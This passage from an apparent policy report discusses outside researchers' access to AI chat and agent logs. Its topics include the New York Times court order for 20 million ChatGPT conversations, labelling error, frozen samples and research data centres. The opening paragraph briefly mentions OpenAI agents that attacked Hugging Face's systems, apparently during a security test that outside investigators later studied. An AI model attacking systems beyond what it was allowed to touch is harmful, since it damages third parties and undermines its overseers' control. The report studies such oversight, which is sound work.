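Outsiders have studied agents' logs in at least one important case. In August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators also changed its emphasis and tone after the company commented. They said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified.

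On-site inspection can therefore work for agents' logs. But this case was easier than most because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own security test, not handling customers' mail. Six-day visits would also be a slow way to study how millions of people use agents.

### What became of the proposals?

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company was known to have shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful statistics on usage. Of five leading chatbots, only ChatGPT let users download their conversations. Harrington and Vermeulen also found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Companies have since adopted the proposals that required them to give up the least control.

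| Proposal | Who made it | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for donating chat histories | Nicholas; similar idea from Harrington and Vermeulen | Researchers use downloads and GDPR requests; no major provider appears to have a donation button |
| Published usage statistics | Nicholas; broader reports from Harrington and Vermeulen | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google publish some |
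| Direct access to logs | Nicholas | Anthropic's pilot gave three teams grouped results |
| Access programme with an independent mediator | Harrington and Vermeulen | Article 40 will offer something similar for ChatGPT; no data yet |
| Safe harbour for good-faith research | Longpre and colleagues; Harrington and Vermeulen | No general EU or US law appears to provide one |

The published statistics are a real improvement on 2024, when outsiders had almost nothing. Nicholas wanted them to focus on high-risk areas such as health care and education, with experts in those areas advising on what to include. The companies' reports have instead mostly described what people use AI for in general. Nicholas also warned that companies could shape such reports to serve their own interests.

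Anthropic's pilot was closer to what Nicholas called indirect access, in which the company runs queries on researchers' behalf. It is the most careful arrangement so far, but a company can end a pilot at any time.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Companies often consider it too risky to release large numbers of conversations for research. But a US court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers and authors who had sued it for copyright infringement. They wanted to see whether the chatbot reproduced their work.

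The news publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying information removed, and the publishers accepted that number. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025).

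In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, while the publishers wanted all 20 million conversations. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and in December she refused to reconsider.

In its appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) objected that its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove other private information, such as a user's finances or immigration status. OpenAI added that the same court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs.

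The other objection was that the plaintiffs didn't need most of the conversations. By their own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were directly relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these by searching for key terms and matching passages, and to describe the rest with automatic labels that did not reveal the text.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that the order had adequately protected users in three ways:

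- OpenAI would produce only 20 million of the tens of billions of conversations it held.
- It would remove identifying information first.
- A protective order already limited what the parties could do with evidence in the case.

Stein also held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method, and that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work could still be relevant. OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair use, and that defence depended partly on what people generally did with ChatGPT.

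OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes "tight access controls" meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. Anthropic had earlier offered five million records of prompts and answers in a separate copyright case, and OpenAI complained that Judge Wang and the Times had relied on that example.

The case is good evidence that sharing conversations at this scale is technically feasible. OpenAI keeps old logs compressed in offline storage, where it can't search their text, so it first had to retrieve and unpack the sample. It received the list of conversations in August 2025, and on 10 December it expected to have the de-identified data ready within days. The job took about four months, which is less than Anthropic's pilot took from start to publication.

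The ruling is weaker evidence that the safeguards were good enough for research. Stein could overturn Wang's order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he did not have to decide whether it protected users as well as possible. A smaller sample makes the vet's conversation less likely to be included, but it doesn't protect her if it is. None of the users had agreed to the disclosure, and a court can override their wishes where a university ethics board probably would not. Researchers also can't simply reuse the data for a study, because of the protective order.

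Data Privacy and Security Insider pointed out that, under OpenAI's proposed alternative, the publishers could not confirm that OpenAI had found everything if OpenAI chose the search terms and ran the searches. The outside teams in Anthropic's pilot had much the same problem.

De-identification also caused problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had made billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and reporters and made the logs harder to search. If this is right, a process meant to protect users removed some of the words the publishers most needed to look for. A researcher studying how ChatGPT cites the news would have the same difficulty.

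On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, though she had not yet decided whether to penalise the company. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The parties were due to discuss privacy safeguards for the conversations in a confidential settlement conference, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Researchers may therefore never learn what terms the parties considered.

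## What would let a second team check a study of AI usage logs?

Unlike the publishers suing OpenAI, researchers who doubt a published study of AI usage logs usually can't read the conversations in the sample and dispute what is missing. They can recalculate the percentages in the Stanford study of Claude from the published groups, but that wouldn't reveal whether Claude had misread thousands of conversations.

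To fully reproduce a study, a second team needs the text of the same conversations, the instructions the first team gave the labelling model, the same version of that model, and the code that grouped and counted its answers. To replicate the study on new data, the team needs a sample drawn by the same rules, the same questions, and a record of how the product has changed since the first study.

### Deleted conversations

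OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; Anthropic, *How long do you store my data?*). Both say they normally keep API requests for at most 30 days, even if nobody asks for deletion (OpenAI, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, 2025; Anthropic, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*).

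| Record | How long the provider normally keeps it |
| --- | --- |
| Chat that a user deletes in ChatGPT or Claude | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude chat from a user who allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Claude chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| API request to either company | Up to 30 days, or not at all under some business agreements |

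A study of API use could therefore lose its data before the first team finishes writing. Consumer chats last longer, but users don't delete them at random. Suppose 10 percent of the conversations in a sample concern health, and within a year users delete 30 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. The second team will find that about 8 percent of the remaining conversations (7 of every 88) concern health, although the first team's 10 percent was correct.

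The GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their data, but it makes an exception where erasure would seriously impair scientific research. A provider might therefore be allowed to keep a research sample intact. It would still have to tell users, who reasonably expect a deleted chat to be gone.

### A retired labeller

When a company withdraws a model used for annotation, nobody outside the company can run it again, whereas human coders can train their successors. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) note in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that "the annotator itself can be retired". Companies also often replace hosted models without notice, according to Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Recording the model version and instructions helps, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026)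 warns that older models can still be hard to recover.

Good records let outsiders rebuild a method while the models it used are still available. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), an outside team used the published instructions for Anthropic's tool, previously called Clio, to rebuild its summarising and privacy-checking steps. The paper gives the dated Claude versions and the setting for how random their answers are, so a third team could copy the setup.

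Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping an open-weight model, which anyone can download and store, as a backup. They tested models on nine labelling tasks from management research. Wherever a closed model did best, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in performance. But a test on the 100 to 200 documents they consider enough could miss a gap of several percentage points. Two equally accurate models can also make different mistakes. A provider could reduce these problems by running both its own model and an open-weight one on its servers during the original study, which would give the second team a baseline it could still run years later.

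A second team would also need the exact instructions given to the model, because guessing the wording could produce quite different labels from the same model. When Cheng and colleagues revised their instructions over several rounds, agreement between the models and human coders rose by 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Groups that change between runs

Anthropic's tool groups open-ended answers with k-means, a standard method. The method starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its answers, and repeats until little changes. The final groups depend on where the centres start and on how Claude happened to word each answer. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data will produce different groups.

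For example, the first run might put 1,900 conversations in a group about tenancy disputes. The second might split them into 1,100 about deposits and 800 about repairs. Neither run is wrong, but a reader who compared the largest legal group in each would think that tenancy disputes had fallen by 42 percent. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

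Saving the wording of the answers and the starting points would let a second team recreate the groups exactly. That would confirm that the code works, but it would also reproduce any groups that formed by chance in the first run. Running the grouping 20 times and reporting which groups keep appearing would be more informative. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the open-ended groups only to see what each category contains.

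### A product that changes

A later sample comes from a different system. The provider may have released a new model, changed the price or attracted new kinds of users, any of which can change what people do. Such a change was useful to METR, which wanted to compare models, but it complicates a replication.

Running the old labeller on the new sample helps separate changes in the labeller from changes in the conversations. Suppose a 2026 study finds that 8 percent of conversations are high-stakes, and a 2027 replication with a newer labeller finds 12 percent. If the old labeller gives 9 percent on the 2027 sample, three of the four points come from the change of labeller and one from a change in the conversations. The second team would need a record of product changes to work out what caused that one-point rise.

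A second sample from the same weeks as the first would avoid the problem of a changing product, if the provider still had the logs. Even without a second team to check the work, two studies running at the same time could share a question. The Stanford and Oxford teams received separate samples of Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, so including the same question in both studies would have shown whether the tool gave consistent answers.

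### Why a larger sample doesn't help

None of these checks shows whether the labels are right. Suppose that 5 percent of all conversations on a service really concern legal disputes, and a team draws 250,000 at random. The typical error from chance is tiny:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 250,000) ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points

Now suppose that the labelling model catches 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other conversations. The team will report

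0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or 9.25 percent

Of the 23,125 conversations that the model flags, 11,875 are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is low, but conversations that should not be flagged outnumber those that should by 19 to 1. The team's estimate of 9.25 percent is therefore 4.25 percentage points too high, an error about 100 times the sampling error. With a million conversations, the sampling error would halve, but the team would still report 9.25 percent.

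A reproduction with the same model would give 9.25 percent too. To find the error, people have to read some of the conversations. Suppose independent readers receive 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, chosen at random and mixed together so that they don't know which are which. They decide that 243 of the flagged ones and 3 of the unflagged ones really concern legal disputes. The team can then correct the result:

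0.0925 × 243/500 + 0.9075 × 3/500 ≈ 0.050, or 5 percent

The corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is much larger than the full study's sampling error but less than a tenth of the error the correction removes. Drawing the flagged conversations separately matters because 200 conversations drawn at random from the whole sample would include only about ten true cases.

It is tempting to measure the labeller's error rates on public conversations instead, and apply the formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

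true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right rates this gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 5 percent. But if the model wrongly flags only 3 percent of conversations in WildChat, where people write more fiction and do less work, the formula gives 7.2 percent. The readers therefore need real conversations from the service under study. With a 90 percent catch rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the 7.8 percent of Claude conversations flagged as high-stakes would really be 3.3 percent, but nobody outside Anthropic knows the actual rates.

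The company's own staff could read the conversations, but they would often have to judge things like whether an answer about medication was dangerous or whether a user really stayed in control. Those judgements affect how good the product looks. The people reading should also know the subject. Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An independent check would therefore require Anthropic to let outsiders read some conversations. If these came only from users who gave permission, the measured error rates might still be inaccurate, because a labeller could do better or worse on the conversations of people who refuse.

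### What each arrangement would make possible

| Arrangement | Check it makes possible | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen sample, held for a fixed period | Reproduction from the original conversations | Whether the sample was complete |
| Archived instructions, code and model versions | Rerunning the labels and groups; asking the same questions of new data | Whether the labels are right |
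| Secure processing environment with readable text | Independent measurement of labelling errors | Whether the provider left records out |
| Outside check of the sample | Whether it represents the logs it came from | Whether the labels are right |
| Budget under differential privacy | Repeated queries with a known limit on what they reveal | What happens in small groups |

Archiving is the easiest of these steps. Anthropic already designs its privacy rules on the assumption that an attacker knows how the tool works, including each study's questions, so the company has little reason to keep those questions secret. Keeping an old model available takes more effort, because the company has to maintain hardware and software that can run it.

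Frozen samples are technically feasible. After a court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations ended in September 2025, OpenAI kept some data from April to September 2025 in separate storage that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. It did so under protest, and users had reason to object to the order because it covered chats they had deleted. A research sample could be far smaller, and the provider could remove any conversations that users later deleted. It could then report how many it had removed from each category, so that a second team could see how much the sample had changed.

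In the same lawsuit, the publishers' lawyers, Maisel and Brook, told the court that OpenAI was to provide the 20 million conversations through a secure environment that they could access remotely. A second research team could use a similar system to read its thousand conversations without taking copies.

#### Is the sample complete?

The lawsuit also illustrates the risk of letting one side prepare the sample. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of misdescribing collections of logs that it had already de-identified and could search. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of conversations in the sample, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI says it complied with the court's order. A researcher would be even less likely than the publishers to discover such a substitution, because researchers can't question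 a company's engineers under oath.

An outside body could record a digital fingerprint of each conversation when the provider draws the sample. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing one word changes the code. Comparing the recorded fingerprints with those of the conversations a second team receives would show whether any had been replaced, deleted or added.

Fingerprints can't reveal conversations that were never in the sample, which was the problem with the US users missing from Facebook's dataset. To detect those, the outside body needs a second source. Suppose volunteers donate 100,000 conversations from the study period, and the provider says it sampled one in every hundred conversations. About 1,000 of the donated conversations should be in the sample, give or take 30 or so. If only 500 are, the provider has left something out. Volunteers aren't typical users,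 so a match wouldn't prove that the sample was complete, but this test could have caught an error as large as Facebook's.

#### Asking the same data twice

Reproducing a study creates another privacy problem. Suppose a group in the first run contains 52 conversations about bankruptcy, and an otherwise identical rerun contains 51. Anyone who knows that a particular user deleted a chat between the runs can guess that it was about bankruptcy. Anthropic considers it impractical to identify people by combining its studies, because each study draws a different random sample. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample, as a reproduction would.

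Differential privacy, which Facebook used to limit leakage, measures how much each answer can reveal. The measure is called ε, and in the simplest accounting the values for all the answers are added together. If the custodian of a sample allows a total ε of 1 and the first team asks 17 questions at 0.04 each, it uses 0.68. The remaining 0.32 allows eight more questions at 0.04 each, so the second team can recheck fewer than half of the results with new queries. It can also reanalyse the answers already released without using any more of the total.

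In a sample with one conversation per user, a simple count at an ε of 0.04 would typically be off by about 35. That error hardly matters for a category of 12,500 conversations, but it makes the count for a group of 50 useless. Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (2025) introduced a tool similar to Anthropic's, but with a formal privacy guarantee throughout. A model extracts keywords, and differentially private methods then form the groups and release the counts. The guarantee holds even if the model fails to leave out private details. A custodian could combine such a tool with a privacy budget and reserve part of that budget for checking the first study.

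### Research data centres

Statistical offices have dealt with many of these problems for decades. Their research data centres let approved outsiders analyse confidential records, such as individual tax returns or census answers, but not take them away. At the US Census Bureau's centres, outside researchers swear an oath of confidentiality and risk prison or a large fine if they break it. Staff check each table before researchers can take it out. Because the statistical office keeps the files, a second team can apply to use the same files and rerun the analysis.

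In France, a certification agency called cascad can rerun a study's code on confidential data, inside the secure centre that holds the data, and certify whether the results match. With a similar agency for AI usage logs, sceptics wouldn't each have to apply for access. The agency's staff could also read the thousand conversations, so that fewer people saw them.

Reuel and colleagues suggest learning from OpenSAFELY, a UK platform on which researchers analyse patients' health records where they are stored. The platform hides the raw records and makes public how researchers use it. This approach would work well for counting messages or rerunning code on labels, but less well for checking whether a model labelled a conversation correctly, because someone has to read the text. The Census Bureau's approach, which gives access to researchers sworn to confidentiality, suits that task better.

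Unlike a statistical office, an AI company also has a product to defend. If it holds the only copy of the sample and decides who may use it, critics may never get access. An independent body could decide who gets access even if the data stayed on the company's servers.

The main burden on researchers is the wait. Approval at a research data centre commonly takes several months, and checking the results for release can add days or weeks. The EU's procedure for vetted researchers is similar, normally allowing up to 80 working days for a decision. Suppose a sample dates from May 2026 and the study appears in late August, as in Anthropic's pilot. A second team that applied on 1 October and waited 80 working days would get a decision in late January 2027. If its analysis took three months, it would finish in late April, almost a year after the provider drew the sample. A provider would therefore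 need to keep a frozen sample for at least a year, and two years would leave room for a slower application or a dispute about the results.
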